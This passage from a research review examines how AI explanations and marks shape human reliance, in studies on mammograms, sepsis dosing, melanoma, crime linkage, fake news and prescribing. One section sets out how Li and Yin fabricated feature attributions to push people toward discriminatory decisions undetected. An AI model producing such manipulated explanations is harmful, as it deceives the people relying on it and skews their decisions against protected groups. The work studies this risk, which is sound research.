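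Readers' own account of these tools is consistent with their relying on the software to find abnormalities. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, many readers assumed that the makers had tuned the AI to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. They saw their job as sorting out the false alarms.

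This division of labour can work well if the software is good enough. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, readers looking through images from a swallowed camera missed 18 of 1,550 lesions with AI boxes, compared with 211 without them. But every lesion they recorded with the AI already had a box, so their results depended entirely on the boxes.

One remedy is to delay the marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared showing marks together with the image and showing them only after people had searched it themselves. People missed fewer targets overall when the marks came second, and they raised no more false alarms. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, having people answer before they saw the AI's advice did not help them learn about food. Searching an image is different because someone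 who has already looked at all of it is less likely to miss something when a mark draws their eyes to one part.

### Doctors at the bedside of a mannequin

Marks on a scan show doctors where to look, while explanations of a treatment recommendation are supposed to help them judge whether it is safe. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested whether doctors use explanations this way in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. They put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated hospital room, wearing glasses that recorded their eye movements. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, and prescribed a dose of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could change the prescription.

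Two of the six recommendations were dangerously high or low. Every recommendation came with four explanations:

- a sentence on how much better the AI rated its recommended dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five features that mattered most to the recommendation
- the three past cases that had influenced the AI most

The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, which was not a significant difference. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra looking almost entirely to the recommendation itself. This may be too strong, because if those averages are for each explanation, as they appear to be, the four together account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations.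 The researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect such a difference.

The doctors also had little reason to study the explanations, which were identical whether the advice was safe or not and so couldn't reveal why a dose was wrong. They didn't need an explanation to be suspicious, because the researchers had deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme. For the blood-pressure drug, the doctors' final prescriptions differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from the safe ones by 0.04. For fluid, the averages were similar (155 millilitres per hour for unsafe recommendations and 171 for safe ones). The experiment shows that doctors may examine strange advice closely without turning to the explanations. It can't show whether a good explanation would have helped them, because every group had explanations and none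 of the explanations fitted the error.

Afterwards, the doctors rated how useful they had found each explanation, and the ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. They rated the past cases lowest, at 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Yet they looked at the past cases more than at the other three explanations relative to size on the screen, 6.1 times as much as expected by chance. They looked least at the list of important features, the explanation closest to a SHAP chart, at 3.3 times.

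Nagendran and colleagues take the mismatch as evidence that ratings are not enough to evaluate explanations. But it is equally a reason to be cautious about gaze, because the past cases were mostly text and the feature list was mostly a picture, and text takes longer to read whether or not it is useful.

### Skin lesions and crime records

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations improved diagnosis. They asked 76 dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each dermatologist saw 16 images, first with an AI's diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an explanation added. The explanation named the features that pointed to the diagnosis and outlined them on the image.

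Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. This 2.8-point gain was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. All of them saw the explanations in the second round, so familiarity with the task could account for some of the gain. The explanations could also have persuaded them to agree with the AI, the same problem as in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment. The dermatologists disagreed with the AI in 109 of 753 diagnoses without explanations and in 95 with them, and the AI was right on about 86.5% of the test images from which the researchers drew these lesions.

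The dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI, both without explanations (19.6 per image, compared with 14.2 when they agreed) and with them (22.7, compared with 16.7). Again, people looked harder when something seemed wrong. They also made more fixations overall when they had explanations, which is unsurprising because there was more on the screen to look at. But we can't tell from the number of fixations whether the outlines moved anyone's eyes from one part of the lesion to another.

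The display in a small study of crime analysts was closer to a table of feature attributions. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency as they looked for offences that the same person might have committed. A tool listed the 20 crimes most likely to be linked to the one under investigation. For each crime, it showed the predicted probability of a link and five coloured cells for features such as distance and similarity of method. A stronger colour meant that the feature had contributed more to the probability.

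One of the six analysts said the colours drew their attention to key information. The eye-tracking data are consistent with this, since the analysts looked most often at distance and similarity of method, which were also among the features that contributed most to the predictions. But analysts already knew these two features best from their work, and might have looked at them just as much without the colours. Nobody used a version without colours, so the data can't show whether the colours made a difference.

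The analysts looked most at each crime's reference number, which they needed to find the case in another database but didn't use to judge whether two crimes were linked. So people can look at something a great deal without it affecting their decision. It is safer to infer that a cell an analyst never looked at can hardly have affected the decision, unless the analyst learned its contents elsewhere. These analysts often did look elsewhere. In 12 of the 16 sessions, they opened a separate table of offenders' behaviour, which didn't depend on the AI, at least ten times, so the tool's colours had not confined them to the five features.

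### A circle on a scan and a bar beside a record

The mammogram results may not carry over to a SHAP chart, because reading a scan is largely a matter of finding things. A tumour may be a faint shadow in a large image, and a reader who doesn't look there won't know it exists. When a patient record shows ten facts on one screen, a doctor can read in a couple of seconds that the patient is 71 and has high blood pressure, and the hard part is deciding how much each fact matters. Highlighting a short record is therefore more likely to change how much a fact counts than to make someone overlook it, as it did for the investors whose decision weights Bauer and colleagues estimated. A long record is more like a scan, because a doctor who has to find one abnormal result among hundreds of pages of notes could easily miss it if other passages are marked.

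The position of the explanation also matters. A circle on a mammogram surrounds the evidence, so a doctor who looks at the mark also looks at the tissue. A SHAP bar usually sits beside the record or on a separate chart, where a doctor can study it without rereading the fact it refers to. The coloured cells in the crime tool fall somewhere in between. An eye-tracker might therefore show that a SHAP chart had drawn people's attention away from the patient's record, even from the facts with the longest bars.

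A mark is also easier to check than a bar. A radiologist can examine the circled tissue and conclude that it is a normal fold, and the readers in Taib's study seem to have been good at dismissing false marks. But if a bar shows that age added eight points to a patient's risk, the doctor can't judge whether eight is too many without knowing how age affects other patients.

Finally, a missing mark and a short bar mean different things. When detection software leaves an area of the breast unmarked, the radiologist can take this as a prediction of no cancer there, and the prediction is often right. A short bar next to a patient's kidney function means only that it had little effect on the model's output for this patient. The result may still be important for a reason the model doesn't cover, such as the choice of drug, so a short bar doesn't justify ignoring it.

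## Placebo, false and manipulated explanations

Adding an explanation to a screen changes several things at once. When a bank puts feature-importance bars beside a predicted default risk of 60%, the loan officer learns which features influenced the prediction. The system also looks more transparent, which may make the officer more confident whatever the bars show. The bars may also change how the officer interprets the prediction, for example by suggesting that it was borderline.

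Researchers can begin to separate these causes by changing the explanation while keeping the case and the prediction the same. Suppose one group of officers sees missed payments marked and another sees savings marked, both beside the same 60% prediction. If the groups' decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the marks must have caused the difference. In the main experiments of this kind, participants saw both the prediction and the explanation.

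### Redrawing the bars

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether someone who controlled only the explanations could steer people's decisions. In each of four tasks, they designed the manipulated explanations to push people toward discriminatory decisions.

| What participants judged | Accuracy of the AI model | Decisions the manipulation favoured |
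|---|---|---|
| Whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | 76% | "More" for men, "less" for women |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend within two years | 62% | "Yes" for Black defendants, "no" for white defendants |
| Whether a text is biased | 79% | "Yes" for Democratic-leaning texts, "no" for Republican-leaning texts |
| Whether a text is toxic | 86% | "Yes" if its target was white, "no" if its target was Black |

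Li and Yin first collected data on how people respond to explanations. For each task, between 42 and 80 people made 15 decisions each, with the AI's prediction and an explanation from SHAP, LIME or a randomly altered version of the two. Li and Yin then trained a small neural network to predict these decisions from the facts of the case, the AI's prediction and the attributions. They also gave the network each feature multiplied by its attribution, because highlighting may redirect people's attention. The network predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

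Next, software searched for attributions that would lead the network to expect the favoured decision. In symbols, it looked for the attributions e′ that

minimise loss[H(x, y, e′), target decision], subject to sign(Σ e′ᵢ) = sign(y)

where H is the network's forecast of the human decision, x is the case and y is the AI's prediction, coded as +1 or −1. The condition requires the bars to add up to a total on the same side as the prediction. The search started from random numbers and never consulted the AI model, so the results were fabrications rather than edited SHAP charts.

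For example, suppose the AI predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, and the manipulator wants participants to answer "less". With invented numbers, the two explanations might look like this:

| Feature | Original attribution | Altered attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Master's degree | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Managerial job | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Works 45 hours a week | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Female | −0.05 | −0.25 |
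| Total | +0.35 | +0.05 |

Both versions support "more" and show the same prediction, but the longest bar in the altered version is a reason to answer "less".

Li and Yin then gave 913 new participants the same AI predictions with SHAP, LIME or manipulated explanations. They measured fairness by comparing two error rates between groups. In the income task, the false positive rate is the share of people earning less than $50,000 whom participants judged to earn more, and the false negative rate is the share of high earners whom participants judged to earn less. If the false positive rate is 10% for women and 30% for men, the difference is −20 points. A difference of zero would mean equal treatment.

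The manipulated explanations made decisions less fair than SHAP or LIME did, but on only one of the two fairness measures in each task. The gap in false positive rates widened significantly in the income and reoffending tasks, while in the toxicity task the increase was significant only at the 10% level. In the biased-text task, the gap in false negative rates widened significantly instead. The regressions adjust for participants' trust in the AI, which they reported after seeing the explanations. If the explanations changed that trust, the adjustment could distort the estimates.

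Participants' ratings gave little sign that they had noticed anything wrong. They rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent, useful, satisfying and easy to understand as the real ones. The main exception was the toxicity task, where people who saw LIME explanations trusted the AI significantly more than people who saw manipulated ones. However, each participant saw only one type of explanation, so nobody could compare the two. The survey also didn't ask whether they suspected a fault. People told to look for tampering might have noticed it more often.

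The same technique can also help people. In a second experiment, Li and Yin set the target to a statistical combination of the AI's prediction and an estimate of what a person would decide unaided, which is often more accurate than either alone. Explanations built for this target significantly raised accuracy in every task except toxicity, where participants already scored above 80%. The explanations that helped people most were also made up, which is awkward for transparency.

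### Random bars

Comparing manipulated explanations with SHAP and LIME can't show how merely having an explanation affects people, because every participant had one. A placebo explanation, which looks real but contains no information about the model, comes closer to testing this. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave some of their 796 online participants placebo bar charts, which showed randomly chosen features with random weights in the same style as the real charts.

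Participants saw two models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings and had to pick the one that would be more accurate on new listings. For each model, the screen showed its prediction for one listing, how far off that prediction was, and the bar chart. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test listings were all in New York, so the New York model was the correct choice.

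Besides SHAP and the placebo, the researchers tested ridge and lasso regression, two kinds of linear model whose coefficients serve as their own explanation. Half of the design used 19 features and the other half used 27. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Version | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 features | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| 27 features | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
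| Overall | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

SHAP beat the placebo by 6.8 points overall, mostly because of the version with 27 features. Lasso did no better than the placebo, and ridge did worse. Dinu and colleagues conclude that feature attributions were marginally useful in this task.

The researchers suggest that participants who saw random bars may have scored 60.2% by relying on the models' displayed errors. Choosing the model with the smaller error on the displayed listing would have been right in five of ten trials with 19 features and six of ten with 27, which almost exactly matches the placebo group's scores. The instructions had warned participants, however, that the model with the smaller error wouldn't always be better.

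SHAP's advantage is also doubtful, because SHAP explained different models. With 27 features, the New York and Los Angeles models behind the SHAP charts scored 0.65 and 0.29 on the test listings, while the two ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46. The wider gap probably made the better model easier to spot in the SHAP group, regardless of the bars. Choosing between models is also a different task from deciding about a case, so a person could be poor at the first and still use a bar chart well when pricing an apartment.

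The experiment had no group without bars, so it can't show whether a placebo is better or worse than nothing. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) included that comparison, but with written explanations. Participants judged how large a model's error was. They all had a SHAP chart, along with a text generated for that case, a placebo text generated for a different case, or no text. Accuracy was 47.9% with the real text, 45.8% with the placebo and 45.0% with no text. These differences could easily be due to chance.

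Confidence did change, averaging 3.95 with the real text, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.81 without any text. The increase over no text was significant for the real text and just missed significance for the placebo (p = 0.051), and the two texts did not differ significantly. An explanation may therefore make people more confident even when it describes a different case.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews earlier placebo experiments, which had mixed results. In one, placebo explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. In another, they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. In an earlier chess-puzzle study by the same researchers, people did significantly better on tests after useful explanations than after placebos.

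When real explanations do no better than placebos, people may have ignored them, or there may have been nothing to gain. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to tell which, by estimating how much an ideal user could have gained. It reanalyses two experiments, one of which is Lai and Tan's hotel-review task, which included a version with randomly highlighted words. For that task, it estimates that perfect use of the explanations could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% over the prediction alone. A placebo comparison is much more informative when researchers know the possible gain in advance.

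### The right bird for the wrong reason

Correct advice can also come with an incorrect explanation. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) asked 136 people, 83 of them classed as experts, to identify 12 birds from photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's identification with an explanation and answered again. Each person saw three birds for each combination of correct or incorrect advice and correct or incorrect explanation.

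Some participants read a short description of the bird, and others saw the three photographs that the system treated as most similar. Neither kind of explanation was a feature attribution. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong if it didn't fit the species the AI had named. One description gave a cerulean warbler a grey head, which the species doesn't have. In another case, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler but illustrated its answer with a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

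"Wrong" therefore means false about birds, whereas Li and Yin's explanations were false about the model. An explanation can be false about the bird but true about the model. If a model mistakes a shadow for a grey head, for example, a false description of the bird might accurately explain the model's prediction. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that there is no agreed truth about what the correct explanation of a prediction should be, which makes it harder to establish that an explanation is false about the model.

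A wrong explanation made participants who had started with the wrong answer less likely to switch to the AI's correct one. The effect depended heavily on the explanation's format. Among non-experts, wrong photographs reduced switching by 26 percentage points, but a wrong description reduced it by only 3. One sentence in the paper reports that non-experts switched more often after wrong explanations, but this conflicts with both the regression and the breakdown by format.

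When the AI's advice was wrong, explanations that matched it did harm. Experts who had started with the right answer kept it 29% of the time if the photographs matched the AI's answer and 57% of the time if they didn't. Half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, so explanations that persuaded people to follow the AI helped on some birds and hurt on others. This probably explains why the correctness of explanations had no significant effect on final accuracy overall. Non-experts, however, seemed to do worse with wrong photographs, scoring 37% with them and 49% with right ones.

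Spitzer and colleagues sorted explanations that existing software had produced instead of making a right and a wrong version for every bird, so their comparison is partly between different birds. A bird that looks unusual for its species may be given mismatched photographs and also be harder to recognise, and people might hesitate over it whatever the explanation. Li and Yin's design does not have this weakness.

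False explanations may also leave people with false knowledge. In *Don't Be Fooled: The Misinformation Effect of Explanations in Human–AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style with no support, advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or advice with incorrect ones. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, people did worse during the task and later, when they classified buildings alone. They also reasoned less well about the styles. The investors in Bauer and colleagues' study also kept a misleading emphasis after the bars were removed, but the architectural explanations were false statements about the world, which people could reuse directly.

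### Content, presence or a clue about the prediction

The designs differ in which causes they can separate:

| Design | Content of the explanation | Mere presence | Inference about the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated bars against SHAP and LIME | Changed decisions | Equal in all groups | Not ruled out |
| Random bars against real ones | Little benefit, and the models differed | Not tested, as everyone had bars | Not tested |
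| Text from another case against real text and no text | No measurable effect on accuracy | May raise confidence | Not tested |
| Right and wrong explanations of birds | Small effect for descriptions | Equal in all groups | Likely for photographs |

The mere presence of an explanation can't explain Li and Yin's results, because every participant had one. Inference is harder to rule out, since participants who already knew the AI's answer may still have used the bars to judge the AI's confidence. In the example above, the total falls from +0.35 to +0.05. A participant who weighed the positive bars against the negative ones, ignoring which features they belonged to, would also have become less inclined to answer "more".

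Li and Yin report that the correlation between the totals and the AI's predictions was 0.88 to 0.97 for SHAP, depending on the task, and 0.38 to 0.73 for the adversarial explanations. LIME's correlations were similarly low (0.40 to 0.78), but its users still made fairer decisions, so a weak correlation isn't enough to produce the effect. However, the manipulation may have made totals systematically weaker for women with a high predicted income and stronger for men, which a correlation wouldn't reveal. The experiment also didn't estimate decision weights, so it is unknown whether participants gave more weight to a person's sex or simply followed the balance of the bars.

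In the bird experiment, the results for photographs are more naturally explained by inference. In 90% of the cases where right advice came with wrong photographs, the three pictures did not all show the same species. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency made people doubt the AI. Participants could doubt it for that reason without learning anything about plumage or beaks. False descriptions gave no such obvious signal and had much less effect.

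A cleaner test of explanation-only assistance would remove the prediction and keep the total of the feature scores constant. One group of loan officers might see +40 points split between time in the job and missed payments, while another might see the same +40 split between rent and savings. Both groups could infer the same predicted risk from the bars, so any difference in their decisions would have to come from the highlighted features.

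## Explanations attached to wrong advice

An explanation can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it. SHAP produces bars for a model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones, and a language model can write a fluent argument for either. Readers may notice that the reasons are weak and reject the advice, or find them convincing and follow it. To find out which is more common, researchers compare people who see only a prediction with people who see the same prediction and an explanation, so these experiments don't test explanations without predictions.

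### Twelve cars and a SHAP chart

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. 102 of them also saw a SHAP chart with the AI's answer. The model was originally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it wrong about half of the cars.

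Each decision had only two possible answers, so changing an answer either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Matschak and colleagues counted these two kinds of change separately. After seeing the AI's answers, participants corrected an average of 0.60 of their 12 decisions and changed 0.995 from right to wrong.

This doesn't prove that people were gullible. Suppose the AI is right about six of the 12 cars, and a participant without help judges four of those six correctly and four of the other six. The AI's advice could then spoil four correct answers but fix only two mistakes. Even someone who gives equal weight to good and bad advice will make more harmful changes than helpful ones.

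The two averages also cover both groups, so they don't show the effect of the SHAP charts. The correlations in the paper imply that people with a chart worsened about 0.3 more decisions than people without one, and improved about 0.1 more. With 200 participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The researchers' case that explanations encourage over-reliance comes from a statistical model of a post-task survey. Participants who saw charts found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both views were associated with more worsened decisions. Transparency was also directly associated with fewer worsened decisions, but not strongly enough to offset the other two associations.

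This chain is fairly weak evidence of harm. Multiplying the link from charts to transparency (0.192) by the overall link from transparency to worsened decisions (0.173) gives about 0.03, a very small effect. Participants also took the survey last, so some may have called the AI competent because they had just followed it several times.

### Highlighted words in true and fake news

Yao's (2026) master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, compared several ways of showing the same SHAP values. For each of 25 short news items, the 70 participants judged whether it was true or fake, saw one of five screens, and then answered again. The AI was wrong about ten of the items.

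Every participant used five screens, with different news items on each. One screen had no AI, and another showed only the AI's prediction and the model's estimated probability that it was correct. The other three added coloured highlights to the words with the largest SHAP values. One of these showed all the highlights at once, one showed three at a time when the participant clicked a button, and one showed three at a time with a warning that the model may fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events.

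The table gives the results for the four screens with AI. The third column of figures, calculated from the counts in the thesis, covers only cases where the participant's first answer was right.

| Screen | AI wrong: final answer matched it | AI wrong: switched to its answer | AI wrong: switched, if right at first | AI right: final answer matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.7% | 32.1% | 45% | 91.4% |
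| All highlights at once | 61.4% | 32.9% | 46% | 91.0% |
| Three highlights at a time | 58.6% | 22.1% | 36% | 94.3% |
| Three at a time, with warning | 52.1% | 27.1% | 38% | 87.6% |

The ordinary SHAP display made practically no difference. People ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 86 of 140 cases when they saw all the highlights and in 85 of 140 when they saw only the prediction.

People can agree with an AI's wrong answer without over-relying on it. Across the four screens, people's final answers matched the AI's wrong ones 58.2% of the time, but in about half of those cases they had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing any advice. An experiment that records only final answers would count all of these matches as over-reliance.

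Showing the highlights gradually seems to have reduced harmful switching from 32.9% to 22.1%. Part of that drop arose because more people in the gradual condition started with a wrong answer, so fewer had a correct one to abandon. Among people who started with the right answer, harmful switching fell from 46% to 36%. The warning lowered agreement with wrong advice by 6.5 points, but it also lowered agreement with right advice by 6.7 points, so it may have made people warier of the AI in general without making them better at spotting its errors.

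None of the planned comparisons between screens was statistically significant. The sample was small and came mostly from personal networks and student communities, so gradual highlighting could still have a useful effect. The thesis's results are consistent with an earlier experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), in which people followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without explanations, 62.5% with feature-based explanations and 70.9% with predicted outcomes as explanations. Bauer and colleagues' investors even followed the model less often when they saw LIME bars. Feature attributions seem to add little to the over-reliance that a prediction on screen already causes.

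### A written case for the wrong drug

A SHAP chart lists features and numbers for the reader to interpret, whereas a language model's written explanation is usually an argument for an answer. The written explanation can also include general knowledge that is true but not enough to decide the case.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on 257 medical students in Wuhan, who made 3,855 decisions about which of five drugs to prescribe. For each patient, students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and divided the points again. About half the students also saw a written explanation of the advice.

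One patient was a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate 30%. According to its explanation, fenofibrate is particularly effective against severely raised triglycerides, but statins such as atorvastatin should come first in very high-risk patients. A student who knows less than the model can hardly tell from the explanation whether the advice is right.

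| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct drug, AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Probability given to the correct drug, AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Implied accuracy of the AI, AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Implied accuracy of the AI, AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Explanations helped by 6.3 points when the advice was right and hurt by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The clearest evidence of over-reliance comes from students who first chose the correct drug and then saw wrong advice. They gave the correct drug a probability of 35.7% after advice alone and 21.3% after advice with an explanation. Explanations helped students who first chose the wrong drug and then saw right advice by about as much, raising the probability they gave the correct drug from 74.6% with advice alone to 88.4%.

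The implied accuracy in the table is how reliable the AI would have to be to justify the change in a student's answer. If *p* is the probability a student gives a drug before the AI recommends it, and *q* is the probability afterwards, Bayes' rule says that

q = pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ) / 4]

where μ is the AI's accuracy and its errors fall equally on the other four drugs. A student who starts with 20% on every drug and moves to 88% on the recommended one is acting as if the AI were right 88% of the time.

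Khanna and colleagues emphasise that when explained advice was right, students treated it as 15.2 points more accurate than it was, and when it was wrong, as 6.2 points more accurate. But most of the first gap was there without explanations. Students who saw only the advice treated it as 10.9 points too accurate when it was right, so the explanation added about four points. Some of the excess trust in right advice may even have been reasonable, because a student can recognise the right drug once someone names it, but that can't explain why students also trusted wrong advice too much.

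Because the AI was right 73% of the time, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would reduce overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 44% of the time. This calculation treats a point gained and a point lost as equally important, which may not be true of prescriptions.

Some students saw GPT-4o's two leading options with probabilities, as in the atorvastatin example, and others saw a single recommendation. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with probabilities and by 3.1 points without them, which the researchers take as a sign that probabilities make the harm worse. But even with wrong advice and an explanation, students who saw probabilities gave the correct drug 11.6% of the time, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation. Their accuracy fell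 further because it was higher without explanations. The difference between the two drops could also be due to chance.

### Rejected proposals

In a field experiment, written reasons also made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied 228 people who made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 real entries to a health challenge run by MIT Solve, a social-innovation programme. One group worked without AI, one saw GPT-4's recommendations to pass or reject each proposal, and one saw the same recommendations with written reasons.

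Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended than evaluators without it, a comparison that accounts for how often they would have agreed with the AI anyway. The effect was stronger when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators followed recommendations more often when the AI also gave written reasons, but their decisions were no better.

Versions of the research by Lane and colleagues differ on whether explained recommendations were better than no AI. In the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. In a newer version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions, and the written reasons led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. The panel's opinion is a reasonable standard, but nobody yet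 knows which proposals would have succeeded.

An evaluator's main advantage over GPT-4 is knowledge the model lacks, such as first-hand experience of clinics like those a proposal would serve. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that people use less of this knowledge when they can see a language model's reasoning. This is a problem for any system that relies on people to add what the model misses.

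However, written explanations don't have to support the recommendation. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm chose which of several analyses by a language model to show beside an AI's recommendation. With the selected analyses, people judging incomes and the risk of reoffending made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately.

### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues make the most developed argument that explanations can reduce over-reliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. If the explanation is as hard to follow as the task is to do, people may as well accept the advice or ignore the explanation.

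The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but if the AI's route is marked, people can quickly see whether it runs through a wall. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, people followed fewer wrong answers than when they saw only the AI's prediction. The difficulty of the explanation and the size of the reward for a correct answer also affected over-reliance, as one would expect if people were weighing effort against reward.

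A maze is an unusually favourable case because people can use the explanation to prove the advice wrong. They can rarely do this with SHAP bars, which are hard to check against a single file.

The MIT Solve experiment, which used a more realistic task, offers some support. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier paper on it, distinguishes objective, quantifiable criteria from subjective ones that depend on personal judgement. Written reasons raised the rate at which evaluators followed the AI by 12 points on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on objective ones. This fits the idea that people resist persuasion when they can easily check the AI's advice. But evaluators may also have been less sure of their own views on subjective questions, and so easier to persuade.

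Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that written explanations worked very differently in two kinds of task. The researchers originally titled the paper "The Persuasion Paradox" and wrote in its abstract that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. In August 2026 they posted a revision with a much more cautious title and conclusion, as SmarterArticles describes in *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026).

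In the first task, 100 university students chose the missing panel in grids of abstract shapes. They were split into five groups of 20. One group worked without AI, and the other four saw an AI's predicted answer, which was wrong for four of the ten puzzles. Error recovery, the share of those wrong predictions that people replaced with the correct answer, was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% when people saw the probability the model gave each option. The differences among the four groups with AI were not statistically significant (p = .055).

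Low error recovery doesn't always mean over-reliance. Students without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so some of those who failed to recover may have rejected the AI's answer and chosen another wrong one. The probabilities may have directly helped the students who saw them by showing which other options the model rated as likely. The two groups also got their predictions from different models, so they may have faced different mistakes.

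The second task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Another 80 students answered ten questions each, and the AI was again wrong on four of them.

| LSAT format | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong ones | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
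| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The group that saw them was also the only one to do better than the AI, which scored 60%. The paper gives the same test result for error recovery and accuracy, so one is probably a misprint, but follow-up tests support the advantage in accuracy.

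Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written question. A student can compare each step of the explanation with the passage and find the one that doesn't follow. To check a written explanation of a shape puzzle, the student has to turn the words back into shapes, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. The cost-of-checking account predicts this pattern. However, the two tasks also used different models, and the explanations may have differed in quality.

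The medical students also had text to check, but explanations of wrong advice still misled them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, but a student has to know some pharmacology to find the flaw in an argument for atorvastatin.

### More confidence, much the same reliance

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study, found that on average explanations had little effect on clinicians' reliance on a model. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of the fetus in each of 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data, so it was not a feature attribution.

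The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the prediction, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Clinicians agreed with the model 70% of the time before they had explanations and 73% afterwards, which was also not a significant change. Their confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. This increase was significant but tiny, and the test appears to have treated each image rating as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

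The averages hide large differences between clinicians. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve more. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, by contrast, intensive-care doctors' ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at each explanation.

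More agreement with the model would have helped in this study, because the model's average error of 9.4 days was lower than the group's. Nicolson and colleagues therefore count reliance as excessive only when someone relies on the model for an image where it did worse than that person had done alone. By this definition, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance once people had explanations.

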